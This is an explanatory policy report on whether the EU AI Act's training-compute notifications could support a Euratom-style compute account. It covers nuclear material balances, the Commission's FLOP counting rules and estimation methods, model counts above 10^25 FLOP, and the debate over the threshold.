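# The EU AI Act's training-compute notifications as a basis for regional compute accounting

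## What is a safeguards system, and what would it mean to account for compute?

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. If training such a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer has to notify the European Commission, the Union's executive. The Commission therefore receives figures about some of the largest uses of computing power in the world. Since the late 1950s, it has also received far more detailed figures about uranium and plutonium, which it uses to keep a running account of the Union's civil nuclear material under a system called Euratom safeguards. Whether the AI Act's notifications could grow into a similar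 account for computing power depends on what such an account consists of and how much of it the Act already supplies.

### Compute and the AI Act

In AI, "compute" means computing power. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers with decimals. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly using a large amount of example data. Training compute is the total number of FLOP the developer uses to produce the model. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors that perform many of these operations at once. Operators install thousands of them in data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and cabling to keep them running together.

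Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, so it relates to training compute as speed does to distance. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second, which is the right order of magnitude for current hardware, would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need just under twelve days at full speed, or about a month at 40% of full speed. A developer who wants to cross the Act's threshold in a reasonable time therefore needs many chips and a facility to house them.

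Compute appeals to regulators in large part because it has this physical footprint. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs draw so much electricity that an outsider can detect them. Governments can use export controls or licences to keep advanced chips from a buyer. Operations can also be counted, and the count is a rough proxy for what a model may be able to do.

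The AI Act relies mostly on counting. It binds the provider, the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and propose fines. But the provider supplies the compute figure. Ansari finds that the EU, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary arrangements all rely on self-reported numbers, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem seventy years ago, because the people who hold nuclear material are also the ones who know how much of it there is.

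### How Euratom safeguards work

Safeguards are the measures by which an authority checks that nuclear material is where its holders say it is, and that they use it as they declared. The better-known system belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which verifies governments' promises not to build nuclear weapons. Europe's own system dates from January 1958, when the treaty founding Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, took effect, twelve years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA its main job. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, traces the European system largely to trade. The United States, then the largest supplier, would export nuclear material only for civilian use and only if it stayed traceable. A wish to keep Germany from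 acquiring the bomb also played a part.

The legal core is Article 77, in Chapter VII of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). It requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its "intended uses as declared by the users". The Commission therefore checks how material is used against what its user declared, and Article 84 forbids it to discriminate between intended uses. (The system excludes material in military processing or storage, which in today's EU concerns France.) A compute account on this pattern could likewise check declarations without anyone deciding which AI models a company may build.

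Euratom law also differs from the IAEA's system in that it binds the operators of nuclear installations directly, whereas the IAEA has to negotiate agreements with states. Mildenstein stresses that these operators report to the Commission and that their own governments have no right to intervene. The AI Act is closer to Euratom in this respect, because it also binds companies directly and makes the Commission their supervisor.

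The treaty leaves the detail to a regulation. For twenty years this was Regulation 302/2005, which was replaced on 6 July 2025 by *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025). In announcing the change, the European Commission (2025) cited a 2022 evaluation, which found that the old rules had worked but had gradually lost effectiveness as technology advanced. The new rules reduce the requirements for people who hold small amounts of nuclear material, and involve the Commission earlier when someone plans a new plant. Operators have used new questionnaires to describe their installations since December 2025, but the old forms for accounting reports stay in use until October 2028.

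The reporting cycle starts before any material arrives. An operator planning a reactor or a fuel plant files a preliminary declaration once it has defined the main design options, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first consignment is due. The questionnaire for a reactor has 59 headings, including the layout of the fuel store and where inspectors might fit seals and cameras. The Commission uses the declaration to issue a decision for the individual plant, dividing it into material balance areas, which are zones for which the operator can determine what enters, what leaves and what is there. In the same decision, the Commission sets the points of measurement, the form of the records and the frequency of stocktaking.

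From the day it holds material, the operator keeps accounting records of the quantities and operating records of the measurements, calibrations and shipments behind them. Within 15 days of the end of each month, it must send the Commission an inventory change report, even if nothing has moved. Every calendar year, and no more than 14 months after the last time, it takes a physical inventory by measuring the material it actually holds. Within 30 days, it sends a list of every batch and a report comparing the accounting records with the measurements. If material seems to be missing, it must send the Commission a special report at once. It must also give advance notice of larger imports and exports.

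These reports are in grams, but the European Commission's regulation defines "larger" using a different unit, the effective kilogram, which weights material by its type and its enrichment (the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so 400 kg of uranium at 5% counts as one (400 × 0.05² = 1). Ten tonnes of natural uranium also count as one. Places that hold one effective kilogram or less can get simpler rules, much as models below 10^25 FLOP are not presumed to pose systemic risk.

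Commission inspectors, who have a treaty right of access to sites, data and staff, then check the paperwork against the plant. They look for inconsistencies in the accounts, differences between the declared and actual design, and signs of diversion. According to Mildenstein, citing a 1997 study, they do not routinely search for undeclared activities, for instance by analysing environmental samples. A secret stock that was never recorded would therefore not show up as a discrepancy in the accounts. An additional protocol, in force with Euratom and its member states since 2004, gives the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared activity. Any account of compute would likewise miss undeclared data centres unless someone also searched for them.

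If an operator breaks the rules, Article 83 of the treaty gives the Commission four sanctions of rising severity: a warning, the withdrawal of financial or technical assistance, up to four months under outside administration, and the removal of some or all of the material. Fines are not among them. Mildenstein counts eight sanction decisions, the latest in 2006. Seven were warnings to operators, including those of the British sites at Dounreay and Sellafield. In the other, in 1990, the Commission placed the German fuel maker ANF under administration. The small number of decisions could mean either that operators comply or that the Commission prefers to settle matters quietly.

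### The material balance

At the centre of all this reporting is one subtraction. For each material balance area, between one physical inventory and the next, the operator calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the book inventory, what ought to be there. The closing stock is what the operator actually measured.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium. It receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg, so the books show 130 kg. The physical inventory comes to 128.5 kg, which leaves 1.5 kg unaccounted for.

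Whether that is alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted For*, the difference should be zero for material in separate items, such as finished fuel assemblies, and anything else points to a mistake or worse. Some difference is normal for loose powder, liquid or gas, because every weighing and every sample carries an error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the expected uncertainty for each type of plant, as a standard deviation: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, and 25% for separate waste stores. For the 400 kg that entered the plant, 0.5% is 2 kg, so a difference of 1.5 kg is within one standard deviation and gives no reason to suspect a loss.

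If the closing stock had instead come to 122 kg, the difference would have been 8 kg, or four standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about once in 30,000 balances, so the Commission would want an explanation. Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" for plutonium, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

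The method becomes less sensitive as plants grow. With ten times the throughput and the same relative precision, the standard deviation rises to 20 kg, and a missing 8 kg can no longer be distinguished from measurement error. Accounting can also be too slow. The IAEA estimates that plutonium metal could be made into a weapon component in seven to ten days, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. A yearly stocktaking might reveal missing uranium in time, but certainly not missing plutonium. Safeguards authorities therefore supplement the accounting with seals, cameras and interim checks. Their conclusion that nothing is missing is still always partly a statistical judgement.

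### Who has proposed this for AI

People who write about AI governance have borrowed from the IAEA's safeguards system for several years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) has an appendix on the "compute-uranium analogy". A 2023 catalogue by Maas and Villalobos, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), sorted proposals for international AI institutions into seven models, and the IAEA was among the most frequent examples for the model built on enforcement.

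Authors take the IAEA as a model for different reasons, depending on their aims. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), wants an international agency that would harmonise national rules based on compute, and later inspect the largest clusters of chips. Ramiah and colleagues want something more drastic, a way to halt dangerous development. They call the IAEA a "vital role model" because it verifies independently in a field full of secrecy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), their paper, combines identity checks on cloud customers, the tracking of critical components and physical audits of data centres. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest, with continuous on-site verification of how declared sites use their chips. It cites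 the IAEA's 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals as a precedent for monitoring on that scale.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the plainest description of "compute accounting", which it uses to mean estimating the total AI compute a party has used and then checking how much of it the declared uses explain. If they explain nearly all of it, too little is left for a large undeclared training run, at least within the clusters that the account covers. Earlier authors used the term more narrowly, for measuring one customer's compute use on one cluster. Part of the work looks easy compared with nuclear accounting, because chips are separate items. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes counting the chips in data centres by unique identifiers and rates this as feasible in under a year.

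The analogy has weak points, some of which its supporters raise. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the problems for any control based on compute. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as they are now, but better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so a FLOP threshold becomes outdated. Computation also leaves no material to weigh, so a compute balance would have to rest on chips, running time and records. Belfield also raises political difficulties, noting that the IAEA did not agree its model text on inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, and that data-centre owners will worry about their trade secrets.

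Belfield, Ramiah and colleagues, and the draft treaty all take the IAEA as their model, so their proposals would need an agreement between states that does not yet exist. The EU, however, already has a law in force that requires companies to report, and it has a second, European model in Euratom.

### The functions of a safeguards system

Euratom's system performs seven functions, and the AI Act can be assessed against each. The functions depend on one another. For example, an inspector cannot verify a closing inventory if nobody took one, and a heavy sanction achieves little if the authority cannot detect the breach.

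| Function | How Euratom performs it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A defined unit | Grams, in six categories of material; effective kilograms for thresholds | Nobody can add up or compare two operators' reports |
| A register of facilities | Operators declare the technical characteristics of each installation | The authority does not know where to look |
| Opening and closing inventories | Operators take a physical inventory every calendar year | Errors and losses build up in the books unseen |
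| Reports of changes | Monthly reports, with advance notice of larger imports and exports | A sale and a theft look the same |
| Independent verification | Commission inspectors check records and material on site | The account is worth only as much as the operator's word |
| A conclusion | The Commission must satisfy itself that nobody has diverted material | Data pile up and no one answers for what they mean |
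| Sanctions | Four steps, from a warning to the removal of material | Operators can neglect the other duties at no cost |

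## How is training compute counted under the AI Act?

A safeguards account needs a unit that every operator measures in the same way. Euratom has the gram, and the AI Act has the FLOP. Under Article 51(2), a model falls under the presumption when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Strictly, the Article presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and this puts it in the systemic-risk category. (The Commission may change the number, though Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that it had not committed to doing so.)

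Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "cumulative" compute includes, because developers rarely produce a model in a single run. They try out ideas on small models, do one very large training run, and then refine the result in several stages, often using text generated by other AI models. The total depends on which of these steps count towards the finished model.

Under Recital 111, an explanatory note at the front of the Act, training compute includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the details. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base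 its enforcement on them.

Under the guidelines, the Commission counts training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, it checks whether training took more than 10^23 FLOP and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. For this test it counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold it uses the wider, cumulative count. A model can therefore have two correct training-compute figures, and anyone adding up figures from different documents needs to know which count each one uses.

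### What goes into the count

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It considers a complete list impossible because methods change so quickly, but gives examples of what to include and what to leave out.

| Compute used for | Counts? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | The large run that builds the model's general abilities |
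| Fine-tuning | Yes | Further training for particular tasks or behaviour |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Training material that an AI model produces; rejected samples count too |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | Providers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
| Training existing models that the provider merges or builds on | Yes | The compute behind the old parameters carries over |
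| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They test the model without improving it |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs |
| Training auxiliary models | No | For example, a reward model that scores answers during training |
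| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | This repeats operations that the count already includes |

The compute from a failed training run is not counted if the run produced only lessons for the staff. But if the developer restarts from a copy of the model saved before the run went wrong, the general rule would include the compute used to produce that copy, because it contributed to the final parameters.

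The count also continues after release. The Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as one model, including any later development by the same provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the final version makes clear that such work never creates a new model. A provider therefore cannot reset its count by renaming a fine-tuned version. The Commission expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life, although Recital 111 could be read as covering only computation "prior to deployment".

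### Estimating from the hardware

Providers can choose their own method of estimation, and the European Commission describes two. One starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at 20% to 60% for language models.

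A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second by the Commission's figure, performs 3.96 × 10^18 operations per second at 40% utilisation. It reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At 20% utilisation it would need about 59 days, and at 60% just under 20. Someone who knew that the cluster had run for 29 days, but only that its utilisation was between 20% and 60%, could place the total between 5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which isn't precise enough to tell whether it had crossed the threshold.

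If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If the provider uses several types of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so the same cluster working in 8-bit numbers would reach the threshold in about 15 days if utilisation stayed at 40%. A provider that used the peak speed for the wrong format would calculate twice or half the true amount of compute.

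### Estimating from the architecture

The other method starts from the design of the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in training, a forward pass calculates the model's prediction, and a backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which makes six in total:

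training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This approximation is for a dense transformer. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters for every token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The same model would need nearly 24 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

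The larger example corresponds to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues also calculated its compute in more detail and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The extra operations come largely from attention, the part of a transformer that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which takes more computation as texts get longer. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, short enough for the simple formula to work well. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for leading models.

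In a footnote, the European Commission limits the simple formula to models whose parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of input tokens. This excludes almost no models. Even with an input of a million tokens, a few hundred thousand parameters would be enough, and language models have billions. Erben and colleagues give a more useful rule, which is to switch to a detailed calculation when training is mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

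The formula also shows why the Commission prefers compute to parameter count. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because it was trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than pre-training. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model has a 405-billion-parameter model generate 10 trillion tokens of training text and keeps the best trillion. Generation requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 2 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the trillion tokens kept adds 0.4 × 10^24, bringing the total, including pre-training, to 1.5 × 10^25. If the data were publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it would not count, and an identical model would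 fall below the threshold at 6.7 × 10^24.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

The provider's estimate must be, in its best judgement, within 30% of the true value, measured as a share of the reported figure. The European Commission allows this margin because providers often have to estimate before training is complete. Providers should document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. They report the figure to two significant digits, as in 2.3 × 10^25, but with the 30% margin the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. The margin is far looser than the 0.5% standard deviation that the IAEA expects of plutonium fuel plants.

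The two methods can give estimates that differ by more than the margin. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models whose developers had published enough information. On average, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work they cite found differences of up to a factor of two.

A model's training compute could therefore be 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.19 × 10^25 by the other, on opposite sides of the threshold. If the higher figure is right, the lower one is off by 40%, which is outside the permitted margin. But the margin depends on the provider's own judgement, and the Commission lets the provider choose its method.

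Erben and colleagues wanted to require providers to report both estimates, so that the regulator could spot a possible undercount from a large gap between them. They also wanted to compare an average of the two with the threshold. They propose the geometric mean in the main text of their study and the harmonic mean in its annex. For the model above, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25, just over the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just under it. Such cases will be rare, but a rule would have to specify one formula.

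They also argue that precision matters less than it seems, because compute thresholds work on the scale of orders of magnitude. If a provider reports 4 × 10^25 for a run of 2 × 10^25, the model is still above the threshold. This is a good defence of a threshold, but it does not apply to a compute account, which would have to add up many such figures and compare the total with the capacity of known chips. If every provider underestimated by 30%, the missing compute could be enough for several large training runs.

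### Where the methods struggle

Erben and colleagues found no standard method for measuring training compute across different model designs and training approaches. They describe both usual methods as approximations, and several common techniques make them less accurate.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some parts of the model, so the simple formula (6 × parameters × tokens) works only if it counts just the active parameters. For a model that has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for any one token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, counting the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 5.4 × 10^25. The Commission's general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each, would give the right answer, but the annex has no worked example for such a model.

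When a developer assembles a mixture of experts from existing models, the Commission's rule for existing parameters adds up the compute of all of them. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, arguing that the combination mostly reuses abilities its parts already have. For ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, the Commission's rule gives 10^26 FLOP and their method gives 10^25. They concede that a developer could hide compute under their method by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule prevents this, but it sometimes exaggerates what the combined model can do.

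Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because the model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, and much of the compute goes into producing those attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the total.

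In language models, the share of compute spent after pre-training has varied widely. Erben and colleagues estimate this share at roughly 1% for the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, and at about 20% of the whole budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. They say they have little insight into reinforcement learning for reasoning because most companies publish nothing about it.

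Some improvements take very little compute. When the research institute AllenAI trained its model Tülu 405B to prefer better answers, the step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an eighty-thousandth of the compute used for the original model, and the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let providers leave out small items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. The Commission has no such exemption, but its 30% margin leaves room for similar omissions.

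At very low precision, it is unclear what counts as an operation. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler steps on one-bit numbers. For these, Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. But they derive this number from energy savings, and using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. Elsewhere they advise, as the Commission does, counting all operations equally regardless of precision.

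The hardware method works for any kind of training, and Erben and colleagues recommend it as the main method for regulators. However, it cannot separate two processes that share a chip. A provider that runs evaluations and training on the same chips would have to subtract the evaluations from its total some other way, or run them on separate chips. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques, but the Commission's list contains several such exclusions.

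A provider also cannot measure hardware that it does not control. If it buys synthetic data from another company, or generates some through another company's online service, it may not know which chips were used or how many parameters the model has. UltraFeedback, a dataset for training models on preferences, drew on 17 different models, and the compute for many of them is undisclosed. Erben and colleagues would exclude all synthetic data that other models could reuse, treating it like any other dataset, though they acknowledge that Recital 111 counts synthetic data generation. The Commission follows the recital, which is the safer reading of the law, but does not explain how a provider should estimate compute it cannot measure.

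Including synthetic data also means that adding up the figures for different models can count the same compute more than once. If a company uses 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a private dataset and trains three models on it, the full amount counts toward each model. The three figures would then include 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of data generation, three times what the chips performed. They would also exclude exploratory research and evaluations. Simply summing the cumulative compute of a company's models therefore does not give the total compute its chips performed in a year.

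### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission treats a company that further trains another company's model as the provider of a new model only if it changes the model significantly. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below this. The original provider's own modifications always count as part of the original model. If a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear who is modifying it, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the parameters.

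The limit is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a given amount of new data takes about ten times as much compute if the model has ten times the parameters, so a fixed limit would penalise people who work with large models. The Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model noticeably, but it offers no measurements to support that fraction. Out-Law News reported that when the AI Office consulted on the guidelines in 2025, it knew of no existing modification that would bring a company under the systemic-risk rules.

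A company that crosses the limit usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the company takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified version and must notify the Commission.

Often the modifier will not know how much compute went into the original model. If it cannot estimate the figure either, its limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. If the original took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier that knows this can use up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before it becomes a provider, which is more than the Act's own threshold for a new systemic-risk model. Without a known or estimated figure, its limit would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter as much.

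The rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The modification uses less than a third of the original compute, so the second company does not become a provider under the Commission's test. The first company's model remains below the threshold. Neither company has to notify the Commission, even though the modified model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in all. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk, but it would have to find out about the model some other way.

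## Which models cross the threshold, and should it move?

The Act does not explain why legislators chose 10^25 FLOP, but the likely reason is that this threshold covered the leading model of the day and almost no others. They negotiated the rules for general-purpose models during 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by a nonprofit research institute, lists GPT-4 as the first model of this scale, with an estimated training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Even in March 2024, Epoch AI counted few models at or above 10^25 FLOP, a level it called the frontier.

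This fits the legal definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. The developer of a model that crosses the threshold used about as much compute as the leading developers did in 2023, but the model is not necessarily dangerous.

### The case for a filter

In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute was the best available metric for initially identifying which models need a closer look. Compute correlates with capability, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Developers can also estimate it before training ends, whereas capability tests need a finished model. They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and wanted regulators to use evaluations of the identified models, rather than compute alone, to choose safety measures.

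Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is more sceptical. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Much also depends on how people use a model after training. Ansari considers thresholds useful for a first screening but says they cannot regulate what happens once a model is in use.

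Recent evidence supports part of Hooker's case. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took at most 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the figure includes post-training, and calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. According to a reply to the post, the largest Claude models may still exceed 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so some of the leading models of 2026 needed less than a quarter of Grok-3's compute.

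That is a serious problem for ranking models by risk, but less serious for a filter, because 10^25 is low enough that models trained with much less compute than the largest ones still cross it. A filter set too low creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies, but if it is set too high or measures the wrong thing, a dangerous model may get no scrutiny.

Alternative metrics also have gaps. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warned that using loss this way has drawbacks. Pretraining loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, such as the ability to write code, whereas the Act's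 cumulative count includes the compute used in that stage.

### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI's list contains 33 models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. It also includes 22 more that are probably below the threshold, though Epoch cannot rule out that they reach it. The list ends with releases from mid-2025, so it is well out of date, but it is the most detailed public count.

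Many of the estimates are rough. Epoch labels nine of the 33 as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. For eight of the speculative ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure and infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they exceed the threshold. It estimated several others from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models of known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus were too high by that factor, the actual figure would be about 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

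Epoch's count also differs from a legal one:

- The Act requires more than 10^25 FLOP, and Inflection-2 is on the list because its developer reported exactly 10^25.
- Epoch covers the whole world, while the Act applies only to models on the EU market.
- Epoch lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o. If OpenAI built them on GPT-4o, the Commission would treat all three as one model.

Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above the threshold in June 2025, but two Tech Jack Solutions reports from spring 2026 have caused confusion about the number. In April, *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed a count of 12 to Epoch. In May, *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually* cited Epoch for a count of more than 30 and presented the difference as growth within twelve days. The most likely explanation for the 12 is that someone mistook a count of companies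 for a count of models, since the 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers. The May report also puts the growth of training compute at 44 times a year, probably a slip for the 4.4 in Epoch's database.

The true number in December 2026 is certainly higher than 33. During 2024, developers announced about two models above the line each month. At that pace, another 36 or so would have appeared between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, for a total of around 70. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to cross the line within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

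### The dispute over moving it

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which amends details of a law without passing a new one. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block such an act but cannot rewrite it. The power is worded as a duty, in that the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission itself judges when that is.

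The Article mentions two kinds of progress that might justify changing the threshold, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because each FLOP then yields more capability. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to identify only the leaders. The legal definition is another reason to raise it, because it compares models with the most advanced ones, but a model that could help someone make a weapon does not become safer when more capable models are released.

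Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The French developer Mistral is the only EU company on Epoch's list, with two models at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have exempted both.

Other experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted the Commission to revise the threshold and add a mechanism for providers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Act already lets a provider argue, when it notifies, that its model exceptionally poses no such risk. The proposal would presumably make that route easier to use. It would also make a low threshold more tolerable, since a company wrongly classified could challenge the classification.

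American politicians are having a similar argument. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. He put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the cutoff, and argued that it would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. The gap depends on which models count as leading. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the cutoff, and most of the 2026 Claude models took ten times the cutoff or less.

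The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed the threshold review among the year's priorities. The note ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower, presumably those the Commission uses to designate models that the compute test misses.

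As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act on the threshold, though its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The threshold was still 10^25 in the law as it stood on 27 July, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces. That text includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the Omnibus was a response to problems such as missing technical standards.

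### A biology model outside the rules

Moving the threshold would not help with models that never reach the compute test. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one example, ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version.

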